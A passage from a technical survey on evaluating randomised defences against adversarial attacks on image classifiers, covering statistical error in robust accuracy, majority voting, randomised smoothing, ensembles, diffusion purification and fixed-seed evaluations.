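Repeated runs on the same images also don't capture the error from choosing those images. The standard error of a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $S$ randomly chosen images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/S}$. With 256 images, each image accounts for 0.39 points. The standard error is 3.1 points for DiffPure's 39.45% (95% interval about 33% to 45%) and 2.4 points for its 17.19% (about 13% to 22%). Lee and Kim used 512 images, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. They reported 1.44 because their figure covers only the variation between runs.

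Differences of a few points between attacks therefore mean little on such a test set. Under majority of ten, corrected DiffHammer left DiffPure at 38.28% and the ordinary full-gradient attack left it at 39.45%. Kassis and colleagues rightly dismiss this difference, which amounts to three images. They also treat the differences under worst of ten as random, which is less convincing, because DiffHammer left 26 images unbroken and the ordinary attack left 44. That gap would be about 2.3 standard errors if the two attacks had been tried on separate samples of images, and comparing them on the same images is normally more precise.

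Which attack looks best may even depend on the counting rule. Against GDMP, the two attacks were almost level under worst of ten, at 7.81% for DiffHammer and 7.03% for the ordinary attack. Under majority of ten, the ordinary attack was far ahead, at 16.8% to DiffHammer's 25.39%. An attack that concentrates on vulnerable draws is well suited to causing one error but less suited to causing errors on most draws. That would fit all four results, although nobody has tested it directly.

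Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to say what the attacker knows about the randomness and to check that the attack works once the randomness is fixed. They also recommend scoring each image against the attack that works best on it. With a randomised defence, the evaluator should then score the adversarial image from that attack on fresh random draws, so that running more attacks doesn't give the attacker another chance to succeed by luck.

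The most useful thing a paper can publish is the number of wrong draws for each image, together with the number of draws. From the counts 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9 in the invented example, a reader can work out the average and the worst-of-ten score, and the majority score too if the labels are given. The counts also yield worst of $n$ for any smaller $n$. An image with $c$ wrong draws out of $N$ survives $n$ tries with an estimated probability of

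$$\binom{N-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

which is the chance that $n$ draws picked from the $N$ are all right. For two tries, the five images give 1, 0.8, 0.47, 0.33 and 0, or 52% on average. A service that allows three attempts and one that allows ten could then each read off its own figure.

Counting failures over repeated draws also cannot rule out rare failures. At 95% confidence, an image that survives ten draws may still have a failure probability per draw, $q$, as high as 0.26, and surviving 100 draws lowers that bound only to 0.03. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

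A paper should also state which parts of the evaluation shared random draws. If the attack and the final test use the same draw, the score measures robustness against an attacker who knows the noise in advance. If every image in a run gets the same noise, failures are no longer independent across images, and the score can vary much more between runs. With 10,000 images at $q = 0.3$, a correlation of 0.01 between the failures of any two images raises the standard deviation of the score from 0.46 points to 4.6.

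## Averaging and majority voting at test time

A majority vote over several draws gives more consistent answers than a single draw. Its effect on accuracy depends on how often a single draw is wrong.

### When a vote helps

Suppose that there are only two labels, that $K$ is odd so no ties can occur, and that the draws are independent. If each draw is wrong with probability $q$, the vote fails when more than half of the draws are wrong:

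$$F_K(q) = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j} q^j (1-q)^{K-j}$$

| $q$ for one draw | Vote of 11 fails | Vote of 101 fails | Vote of 11 fails at least once in ten submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | under 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 0.001% | 56% |
| 0.45 | 37% | 16% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At $q = 0.3$, a majority vote over 11 draws cuts the failure rate from 30% to 7.8%. But if the attacker submits the image ten times and each submission gets a fresh vote, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 56%, compared with 97% for ten single draws. At $q = 0.6$, most draws are wrong, so the vote raises the failure rate from 60% to 75%.

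Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula for large $K$. It says that an average of $K$ independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2Kt^2}$. The share of wrong draws has mean $q$, and the vote fails only if that share passes one half, so for $q$ below 0.5

$$F_K(q) \le e^{-2K(1/2 - q)^2}$$

To guarantee a failure rate of at most $p$, the defender therefore needs

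$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1/p)}{2(1/2 - q)^2}$$

For a failure rate of one in a million, this gives 173 draws at $q = 0.3$, 691 at 0.4, 2,764 at 0.45 and about 69,000 at 0.49. Halving the distance between $q$ and one half quadruples the number of draws. The bound is somewhat higher than necessary, since the exact formula gives only about 130 draws at 0.3 and 56,000 at 0.49, but the growth is just as steep.

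Countering more tries takes far fewer extra draws than countering a high $q$. To keep the total risk over $N$ tries below $p$, the defender replaces $p$ with $p/N$ in the formula. Protecting against ten times as many tries takes about 29 more draws per vote at $q = 0.3$ and about 11,500 more at $q = 0.49$.

A white-box attacker with unlimited retries against single draws needs only $q$ above zero. A large vote raises that threshold to one half, which is harder to reach, but an image that exceeds it will succeed almost every time.

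With more than two labels, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of draws are correct ($q = 0.6$), a vote over many draws returns the correct label when the wrong draws split evenly between two labels, but a wrong label when they all agree. The two-label formula is therefore the worst case for a given $q$, and an attacker does better by steering the draws towards a single wrong label.

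### Averaging scores instead of labels

A defender can also average the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each label and return the label with the highest average. Suppose that each of the $K$ predictions has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, so the average has variance

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right]$$

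The variance falls as $1/K$ when the draws are independent ($\rho = 0$), but never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ when they are correlated. At $\rho = 0.1$, averaging any number of draws cannot reduce the variance below that of ten independent ones. Fresh draws on a fixed image are independent, but predictions become correlated if they share random numbers or come from several networks that respond similarly to the same noise.

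The formula holds for probabilities, and for labels if a wrong label counts as 1 and a right one as 0. $\sigma^2$ is usually smaller for probabilities, because a hard label has the largest variance possible for a value between 0 and 1 with a given mean. An average of probabilities therefore tends to stabilise after fewer draws. Averaging probabilities doesn't lower $\rho$, however, so some variance remains if the predictions are correlated.

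Averaging and voting can also give different answers. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, 70% of draws give the correct label a probability of 0.55 and the other 30% give it 0.05. A large vote returns the correct label, but averaging returns the wrong one because the correct label's average probability is 0.40. The reverse happens if 60% of draws are narrowly wrong and 40% are confidently right. An attacker who can make a minority of draws confidently wrong would therefore rather face averaging, since a vote caps each draw's influence at $1/K$.

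### Randomised smoothing and the option to abstain

Cohen and colleagues add a significance test to the vote, so that the system can decline to answer when the result is close. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives their prediction procedure in compact form:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to $n$ copies of the image and classify each copy.
2. Count the votes for the two most frequent labels, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
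3. Calculate how likely a fair coin would be to split $n_A + n_B$ tosses at least this unevenly, in either direction.
4. If that probability is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

The level $\alpha$ limits the chance of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's true answer. Abstentions can be far more common than $\alpha$, although *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* describes it as a limit on them. With 100 copies, two labels and $\alpha = 0.001$, the system returns the leading label only if it gets at least 67 votes. If the base classifier gives that label on 60% of noisy copies, the system abstains about 91% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it abstains about 0.1% of the time.

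The test protects against resubmission much better than a plain vote of 11. If the smoothed classifier's true answer is correct, the chance that ten submissions produce a wrong label is at most 1%, however close the vote. For a thousand submissions the limit rises to 63%, so a service that allows unlimited retries needs a smaller $\alpha$. However, an attacker can cause abstentions by moving an image close to a tie. An abstention is safe but annoying if it keeps a door locked, but it defeats a filter that lets through whatever it can't classify.

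A lopsided vote also permits a guarantee about altered images. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier gives the leading label under noise of strength $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier with this $p_A$ would be easiest to fool with a perturbation $\delta$. The answer is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the perturbation lowers the leading label's probability to

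$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and the right-hand side is called the certified radius. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.13 at $p_A = 0.6$, 0.64 at 0.9 and 1.16 at 0.99. In practice, the program replaces $p_A$ with a lower confidence bound from a large sample, often 100,000 noisy copies.

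### Making each prediction less variable

More noisy copies give a better estimate of $p_A$, but they don't change its value. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, raise $p_A$ by replacing the base classifier with an ensemble. They train $k$ networks with the same architecture and method but different seeds, run every noisy copy through all of them and average the scores.

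They analyse the margin by which the leading label's score exceeds a rival's. Noise makes this margin vary from copy to copy. If $\zeta$ is the correlation between different networks' responses to the same noise, averaging $k$ networks multiplies the variance due to noise by

$$\frac{1 + \zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

which is the earlier formula for correlated predictions in another form. The mean margin stays the same on average, so when it is positive, more of the distribution lies above zero. For example, take a normally distributed margin with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, which gives $p_A = 69\%$. With $\zeta = 0.3$, ten networks reduce the standard deviation to 1.22 and raise $p_A$ to 79%. If the mean margin favours the wrong label, the ensemble makes that label more frequent instead.

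For one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that an ensemble of 50 networks would increase the expected certified radius by 191%, compared with 28% for a single network run on 50 times as many noisy copies. Gains over the whole test sample were much smaller. An ensemble of ten networks trained with plain Gaussian noise raised the average certified radius by 21%, from 0.535 to 0.648. With two training methods that already encourage consistent answers under noise, the gains were 7% and 3%. Three to five networks provided most of the improvement.

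To offset the extra networks' computation, they also reduce the number of noisy copies. The program picks a target radius and tries 100 copies. It stops if these are enough to prove the radius, or to show with high confidence that a proof is out of reach. Otherwise it goes on to fresh batches of 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies. Each stage adds a chance of error, so the program divides the permitted error probability by the number of stages.

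In one test with a single network, 75% of attempts ended after the first 100 copies and only 3% reached the last batch. The average number of copies per image fell by a factor of 20. For an ensemble of ten networks, it fell by a factor of up to 55 at a small radius, but only about 6 at larger radii, which require more evidence.

Another shortcut is to skip the remaining networks if the first few agree on a label, and average only the scores of those few. In an ensemble of ten, stopping when the first two agreed made certification 3.25 times as fast and kept 81% of the ensemble's gain. Requiring the first five to agree made it 1.6 times as fast and kept all of the gain.

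An ordinary majority vote can stop early without any statistical correction. In a two-label vote of 11 draws, the result is settled once six agree, so stopping there always gives the same answer as using all 11. This takes 8.3 draws on average at $q = 0.3$ and 6.7 at $q = 0.1$.

### An ensemble with fixed shifts

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages a network's internal features instead of its final scores. The method shifts the image by a few pixels, runs the network up to a chosen layer and shifts the resulting feature map back. It repeats this for many shifts, averages the aligned maps and passes the result through the rest of the network. Stochastic resonance is an older signal-processing technique that recovers detail from a coarsely sampled signal by disturbing it slightly many times and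 averaging the results.

Despite its name, the method was not random in their experiments. Their general description allows random shifts, but the version they tested goes through every whole-pixel shift of up to $d$ pixels in each direction, which takes $(2d+1)^2$ passes (9, 25 or 49 for $d$ of 1, 2 or 3). Resubmitting a picture gains nothing because it always gets the same answer.

Lao and colleagues argue that the attacker's perturbation affects the features differently under each shift, so the effects partly cancel when averaged. If the effects were uncorrelated, averaging over 49 shifts would reduce their typical size to a seventh. Under an attack that took all the shifts into account, however, the mean correlation between the effects ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 across the layers of an ImageNet network. At the last layer, where it was 0.36, the variance formula gives a reduction to only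 about 61% of the original size. Even a correlation of 0.09 gives a reduction only to a third. These figures are rough because the formula assumes equally strong effects at every shift, and Lao and colleagues note that correlations alone don't verify the cancellation.

The method still helps against an attacker who accounts for the shifts, but less. Adding it to a CIFAR-10 network already trained on adversarial examples raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 46.4% to 55.2% when the attacker ignored the shifts, and to 52.4% when the attacker followed the gradients through all of them. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

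They also count the computing resources an attack needs as an advantage of the defence. Attacking one ImageNet-sized picture through all 49 shifts took 10.6 GB of memory, which they call impractical on standard hardware. But an attacker could use less memory by processing the shifts one after another, though this would take longer. On CIFAR-10, the attack took only eight times as long as it did without the defence.

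### Does the number of draws affect robustness?

Däubener and Fischer claim that it doesn't, at least for networks that average their scores over several draws. Averaging more test draws brings the network's gradient closer to the attacker's direction, which should help the attack. But it also shortens the averaged gradient, because the random parts cancel. The margin that the attack removes is proportional to $G_c \cos\alpha_c$, the gradient's length times the cosine of its angle to the attack. Because attack draws and test draws are independent, the expected value of this product is

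$$\mathbb{E}\left[G_c \cos\alpha_c\right] = \left\langle \mathbb{E}\left[-\nabla_x m_c\right],\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\right] \right\rangle$$

Neither factor on the right depends on the number of test draws.

Kassis and colleagues report the opposite for diffusion purification. When they took a majority vote over more purified copies, robust accuracy rose substantially. The table compares their results with those of Däubener and Fischer.

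| Defence | One draw | Ten draws | 100 draws (128 for purifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 35.76% | 36.30% | 36.50% |
| Infinite mixture | 44.67% | 47.23% | 47.96% |
| Input noise of variance 0.1 | 40.63% | 39.93% | 39.67% |
| Dropout of 0.6 | 47.18% | 47.01% | 47.02% |
| DiffPure | 35.16% | 39.45% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 8.59% | 16.8% | 32.81% |

Däubener and Fischer averaged scores and attacked with a single gradient step, always using 100 attack draws. They say in a footnote that their results don't apply directly to label votes like Cohen and colleagues', though they expect the results to carry over. Kassis and colleagues instead counted labels and ran up to 100 attack steps, with 128 attack draws per step for the largest vote and ten for the others. The extra draws for the largest vote should have helped the attacker by improving the gradients, so they can't explain the rise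 in robust accuracy.

The attack's stopping rule probably explains part of DiffPure's rise from 35% to 48% with voting. If the attack also stopped at its first success in the one-draw test, each image had up to 100 chances to be misclassified because of a single unlucky draw. A large vote is much less likely to fail by chance at any step. In that case, the rise overstates what voting would gain against an attacker who submits one finished image once.

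The theoretical argument also has a gap. It shows that the average loss of margin stays the same, but an image fails when its margin drops below zero, and how often that happens depends on the margin's spread as well as its average. Suppose two attacked images have margins with means of 0.5 and −0.5 across draws, both with standard deviation 1. With one draw, they fail 31% and 69% of the time. Averaging ten draws changes these rates to 6% and 94%, but robust accuracy over the two images remains 50%.

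Flat robust accuracy could mean that averaging helps about as many images as it hurts, or that the draws differ too little to change many labels. If more of the attacked images are right on most draws than wrong on most, accuracy should rise. Evidence from the infinite mixture supports this reading. Its predictions varied about two and a half times as much as the Bayesian network's, and its robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points between one draw and 100, several times the uncertainty in the averages. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%, so averaging was removing random errors with or without an attack. The number of draws can therefore affect robustness, but we can't tell from the average margin by how much or in which direction.

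Voting is not a reliable defence even for purifiers. Kassis and colleagues used their smooth, perceptually limited attack to reduce the purifiers' robust accuracy under a majority vote to between 0 and 3%.

### The cost in time

Small votes take only a little longer than a single purification when the copies run in parallel. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Kassis and colleagues purified a single CIFAR-10 image in 5.29 seconds, ten copies in 6.54 seconds and 128 copies in 26.53 seconds. Clean accuracy for DiffPure also improved, from 89.1% with one copy to 91.0% with ten and 92.2% with 128. They recommend ten copies as a practical default and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed. Running copies in parallel helps less with ImageNet images, where one copy took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25.

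These are waiting times for one picture on an otherwise idle processor. A busy service could fill the same batch with other users' pictures, so each extra copy displaces other work, and the processing capacity used per picture is closer to proportional to $K$.

Shifting pictures takes far less time than purifying them. Lao and colleagues measured 0.095 seconds per ImageNet picture for one pass through a ResNet-50, 0.114 seconds for nine passes and 0.158 seconds for 49. Nine passes raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 8.5% to 18.4%, and going from nine to 49 added less than three points.

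Diffusion purification is too slow to give highly reliable votes on images close to a tie. At the measured speed of 128 copies in 26.53 seconds, the 173 draws that guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million at $q = 0.3$ would take about 36 seconds per image. The 69,000 draws needed at $q = 0.49$ would take about four hours.

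## Fixing the seed or removing the randomness

Voting makes a randomised defence more consistent, but when the vote on an image is close to a tie, the answer can still change from one submission to the next. A defender can remove this variation by reusing the same random numbers or by replacing them with a fixed calculation. The defence then always gives the same answer for the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an identical copy. The attacker's other options depend on how the defender removed the randomness.

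### Five designs and a one-pixel change

An attacker who gets the same answer every time they submit an image can change one pixel by one brightness step and try again. The table shows how each design responds to the repeated image and to the changed one. Its entries are deduced from how each design sets its random numbers, not from experiments.

| Design | Identical image sent again | One pixel changed |
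|---|---|---|
| One public seed for all images | Same answer | Same noise, so the answer rarely changes |
| One secret seed for all images | Same answer | Same noise, so the answer rarely changes |
| Seed computed from the image with a secret key | Same answer | New, unrelated noise |
| Deterministic diffusion sampler, fresh starting noise | New draw | New draw |
| Vote over a fixed, finite set of noises | Same answer | Same set, so few votes change |

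With one public seed, the system resets its random number generator to the same value before every prediction. This makes the defence a deterministic classifier, so a white-box attacker can follow the gradients of the exact function that will classify the image.

A secret fixed seed hides which function the defended model computes, but an attacker can learn something about it from every answer. Random resizing and padding has only 12,528 patterns. An attacker could choose images that the model would misclassify under about half of the patterns, so that each answer rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Around 14 such images would nearly identify the pattern. A diffusion purifier has far too many possible noise images to list, but a 32-bit seed can produce only 4.3 billion of them. At the speed that Kassis and colleagues measured for batches of 128, one processor would take about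 28 years to purify an image under every seed, and a thousand processors would take about ten days. A longer seed prevents this search.

The third design computes a seed for each image by feeding its pixels and a secret key into a cryptographic function. Changing any pixel gives an unrelated seed, so the attacker gets a fresh draw. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which allows thousands of imperceptible one-step changes. The failure probability $q$ is likely to be almost the same for all the altered copies, so the attacker can retry nearly as freely as against fresh noise. The defender could round the pixel values before computing the seed, but an attacker can still change the seed by moving a value across a rounding boundary.

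The key also has to stay secret. Otherwise, an attacker can compute the noise for each variant on a private copy of the model, find a variant that the model misclassifies and submit only that one. At $q = 0.01$, this takes about 100 offline trials on average and leaves no failed attempts for the defender to notice.

### Deterministic samplers still start from noise

DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit models, removes the noise that an ordinary diffusion sampler adds at each denoising step. One step is

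$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t), \qquad \hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the current image, $\hat x_0$ is its guess at the finished image and $\alpha_t$ is the noise schedule. The same $x_t$ always leads to the same result.

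A purifier that uses DDIM normally still adds random noise before it starts denoising, so its outputs vary. Removing that noise as well can stop the purifier from working. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) point out in *Purify++* that running the deterministic equation forwards and then backwards restores the input exactly, including the attacker's perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested samplers between the two extremes. They scaled the noise in the denoising steps by a factor $\lambda$ and adjusted the rest of the equation so that the distribution of images at each noise level stayed the same. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 90.51% at $\lambda = 0$, 93.36% at 0.75 and 92.98% at the usual value of 1, while clean accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point. A deterministic sampler with random starting noise therefore kept nearly all of the robust accuracy. The test doesn't show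 whether the extra noise improved the purification or only made the attack harder.

Liu and colleagues found similarly small differences on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with EOT, robust accuracy was 42.19% with DDIM and 47.27% with DDPM, the standard random sampler. For a newer diffusion model, EDM, it was 60.45% with deterministic denoising and 62.50% with random denoising. But when the attacker knew the starting noise, Liu and Wei measured a robust accuracy of only 10.9% for the DDIM purifier.

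### Smoothing over a fixed set

Randomised smoothing becomes deterministic if it uses the same 100 noise patterns for every vote. Lucas and colleagues note that it then loses its guarantee if the attacker knows the patterns. Cohen and colleagues' proof covers the vote over all possible noise, and 100 noisy copies of an image give a fair estimate of that vote only if the attacker chose the image without knowing the noise. An attacker who knows the patterns needs to fool a two-label classifier on only 51 of those 100 copies, regardless of how it would label copies with other noise.

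Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's derandomised smoothing keeps a guarantee by using so few possibilities that the system can check them all. It defends against adversarial patches, small regions that an attacker can alter freely, by showing the classifier one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time and counting the votes from every band position. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 positions if bands wrap around its edge. With bands four pixels wide, a patch five pixels wide overlaps $4 + 5 - 1 = 8$ of them and can switch at most eight votes, so a label that leads by more than 16 votes is safe. A single changed pixel overlaps only four bands, so a lead of more than eight is enough.

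This guarantee has no sampling error because the system counts every vote. But it requires a finite set of possibilities and an attack that affects only some of them. A perturbation spread over the whole image would reach every band.

### Deterministic versions of three defences

Lucas and colleagues tested whether three published defences need their randomness. They made a deterministic version of each defence by fixing the seed, then attacked both versions with PGD on CIFAR-10, using the defences' published code.

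For randomised smoothing, the two versions had nearly the same robust accuracy with about five or more noisy copies, and the original defence used 100. Lucas and colleagues conclude that its measured robustness comes from combining many answers around the image rather than from the unpredictability of the noise. This makes sense because a vote over many known noises closely approximates a vote over all noise, so an attacker gains little by learning the particular patterns. However, the result covers only the attacks they ran, and it doesn't restore the lost guarantee.

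The second defence uses an energy-based model, a classifier that also scores how likely an image is. The defence adds noise to the input, then moves it in small steps towards images the model scores as more likely. It can repeat this on several copies and combine the predictions. Lucas and colleagues compared the random and fixed versions with one, two and five copies, and found nearly identical results at all four perturbation sizes. The noise therefore gave little protection against the attack they used, although a stronger attack might reveal a difference between the two versions.

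The third defence, DiffPure, did depend on its noise. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed seed. When Lucas and colleagues cycled through seeds in order, two seeds gave 83%, and three were enough to match the fully random version.

They take the 67% as evidence that deterministic denoising provides most of DiffPure's robustness. The result with two seeds suggests otherwise. If denoising provided most of the robustness whatever the noise, one additional known pattern should have made little difference, but it recovered 16 of the 21 lost points. This fits the low correlation between attacks made under different seeds.

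### Purifiers tested with known noise

In a fixed-seed evaluation, the attacker knows the exact noise that the defence will use in the final test. Liu and Wei computed a separate seed for each image and each noise step, so that an image met the same noise throughout the attack and the test while different images got different noise. They write the measured robustness as

$$\text{Robust}[f] = \text{Robust}[f_{r}] + \text{Residual}$$

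where $f_r$ is the defence with the test noise fixed and known. They call the first term "bona fide robustness", and attribute the residual to the randomness. The equation holds by definition, because the residual is simply the difference between the two measured accuracies.

| Test of a diffusion purifier | Noise unknown | Noise known | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10, PGD | 71.9% | 23.7% | 48.2 points |
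| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10, PGD with EOT | 59.3% | 23.7% | 35.6 points |
| Liu and Wei, ImageNet, approximate gradient | 63.7% | 29.5% | 34.2 points |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, PGD with EOT | 47.27% | 16.80% | 30.5 points |
| Lucas and colleagues, CIFAR-10, PGD | 88% | 67% | 21 points |

The residual depends on the attack as well as the defence, since adding EOT shrinks it without any change to the purifier. The known-noise column is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. This applies especially to the ImageNet test, where full gradients required too much compute, so the attacker used BPDA, which ignores the purifier's gradient.

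Liu and colleagues tested which part of the noise mattered, using the same purifier. An attacker who knew only the noise added before denoising reduced robust accuracy from 47.27% to 45.41%, while one who knew only the noise in the denoising steps reduced it to 35.25%. These drops total about 14 points, but an attacker who knew all the noise lowered accuracy by over 30 points, so keeping either part secret preserved much of the measured robustness.

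The two groups' known-noise results differ by about seven points on similar test sets of roughly 1,000 images. Differences in the attacks may explain some of this gap. Liu and colleagues took 20 steps of two brightness levels each, while Liu and Wei took 40 steps of about 0.27 levels. The 40 shorter steps can move a pixel only about 11 levels in total, which leaves little room to change direction within a limit of eight. The groups also trained or obtained their classifiers separately.

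### Compression and the robustness that remains

A purifier with known noise still protects some images, even though Liu and Wei found that purification moves adversarial images further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the originals rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification with DDPM, and to 2.81 with DDIM. These results contradict the obvious explanation that the purifier protects an altered image by moving it back towards the original.

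The purifier instead moves the whole neighbourhood of an image somewhere else and shrinks it. With the noise fixed, let $p(x_0)$ be the purified version of the original image and $p(x_0 + \delta)$ the purified version of an altered one. The compression rate is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\|p(x_0 + \delta) - p(x_0)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

A rate of 0.231 means that the perturbation has shrunk to 23.1% of its original size. If an attacker changes the input by eight brightness levels, the image that reaches the classifier changes by only roughly 1.85 levels. The attack fails if fooling the classifier on that image takes a larger change.

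This gives a way to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. Liu and Wei measured the average compression rate with random perturbations. For each purified clean image, they also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier alone. The predicted robust accuracy is the share of images for which this perturbation is larger than the compressed attack. Images the classifier already gets wrong count as needing no perturbation.

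| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted | Measured with known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the starting noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are in the right order and within six points of the measurements. Part of the error arises because the prediction changes steeply with the rate near 0.2. Between the first two purifiers, a difference of 0.01 in the rate changes the prediction by about four points, and the rate has a standard deviation of 0.046. The method also uses the average effect on random perturbations, but an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less.

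As expected, increasing the number of DDPM denoising steps from ten to 150 lowered the rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 35.3%, though more denoising also lowers clean accuracy.

Liu and Wei explain the compression with a simple model in which images follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. A step of size $h$ towards more probable images moves a point, along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, from $x$ to $x - h(x - \mu)/\sigma^2$. Two points a small distance apart therefore end up

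$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

times as far apart. With $h = 0.1$, the distance shrinks to 90% per step if the variance is 1, and to 50% if it is 0.2. After ten steps the figures are 35% and 0.1%. Natural images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so denoising removes most of a random perturbation but largely keeps a change that resembles ordinary variation between images. The initial noising does little of this work. It shrinks perturbations only to about 90% of their size, and the denoising does the rest.

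The ImageNet evidence is weaker. Liu and Wei predict a known-noise accuracy of 42.2% for DDPM on ImageNet but leave the test to future work. They measured 29.5% for a guided-diffusion purifier, well below that prediction even with approximate gradients. However, the clean accuracies reported for the two cases are 73.6% and 68.5%, so the set-ups may not match.

Training can increase the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on noise that included adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 47.27% to 51.46% when the attacker didn't know the noise, and it also helped when the attacker knew all of it.

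### Why the studies disagree about DiffPure

Lucas and colleagues' 67% with a fixed seed is far above the 23.7% and 16.80% in the other two studies. One likely reason is that Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, whose approximate gradients gave weak attacks, while the other two groups computed exact gradients on CIFAR-10. Gradient quality can make a large difference, since Lee and Kim got a 27.5-point drop from better gradients.

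But poor gradients can't be the whole explanation. Nie and colleagues used the same code and reported 70.64% accuracy at a limit of 8/255, well below Lucas and colleagues' 88% for the random version. Even BPDA reduced accuracy to about 81% in other groups' tests. Lucas and colleagues' attack on the random version barely lowered accuracy at all, since DiffPure classifies about 89% of unaltered images correctly. Liu and Wei's ImageNet result also shows that a crude gradient can greatly reduce accuracy once the noise is known, in this case by 34 points.

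Lucas and colleagues don't state a perturbation limit for the DiffPure test, so it may have been smaller. Under the compression account, halving the limit has the same effect as halving the compression rate. At 4/255, DDPM's rate of 0.231 would act like 0.116, and extrapolating Liu and Wei's measurements linearly to that rate gives a robust accuracy of roughly 65%. That is close to 67%, but the extrapolation is rough and isn't evidence that the limit was 4/255.

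Fixing the seed may also have fixed only some of the noise. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but its standard sampler also adds noise at every denoising step. If they fixed only the initial noise, the attacker still faced a random defence. Liu and colleagues measured 45.41% robustness in that case, only about two points lower than when the attacker didn't know the initial noise. The drop in Lucas and colleagues' test was 21 points, so this explanation doesn't fit well by itself.

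Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, software with a fault that could have inflated the random version's score. Liu and colleagues found that AutoAttack's mode for random defences accepts an image as adversarial after the model misclassifies it once, even if the model usually classifies it correctly. Choosing instead the image with the lowest accuracy over 20 evaluations lowered DiffPure's score from 62.11% to 56.25%. The fault doesn't affect deterministic defences, so it may explain some of the random version's 88% but none of the deterministic version's 67%.

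The two studies that use exact gradients agree on the main result and state their limits, so they give the better estimate for DiffPure at 8/255. Rerunning Lucas and colleagues' fixed-seed version with exact gradients, all noise fixed and the same limit would settle the question. Lucas and colleagues' result for smoothing doesn't conflict with the other studies, because smoothing averages over many noise samples before predicting, while DiffPure uses one.

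### Checking a fixed function by brute force

A deterministic defence is easier to check for misleading gradients. Lucas and colleagues propose searching a small slice of the space around an image on a regular grid. They choose $K$ perpendicular directions and divide each into $B$ positions, which gives up to $B^K$ points (531,441 for six directions with nine positions each). If the search finds misclassified points where gradient attacks in the same slice find none, the gradients are probably misleading. With a random defence, a misclassification on the grid might only be the result of an unlucky draw.

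They tested this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and was already known to mislead gradient attacks. Across slices of one to six dimensions, the grid broke 95% of the images that any method could break, compared with 63% for PGD from a single start and 91% from 20 starts. On an undefended network, PGD with ten or more starts broke all such images. The check therefore detected the problem, although extra starts removed most of the gap between PGD and the grid. Searching a small slice can miss adversarial examples elsewhere, so finding none does not prove robustness.

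### Weak random number generators

Fresh noise protects a defence only if the attacker can't predict it. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could in practice know the noise, as in the fixed-seed tests, by learning the generator's seed or starting state. A defence that relies on secret noise therefore needs a cryptographic generator, whose past outputs don't reveal the next one. Many generators designed for simulation lack this property.

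Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson studied a different threat to randomised smoothing, in which an attacker tampers with the random number generator. Smoothing assumes that its noise follows a particular normal distribution. If the noise doesn't, the votes no longer estimate the right probabilities, and the certified radius can be too large or too small. They showed that small changes to the generator can cause such errors while the generator still passes standard tests of randomness.

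## When randomness can protect, and what stability costs

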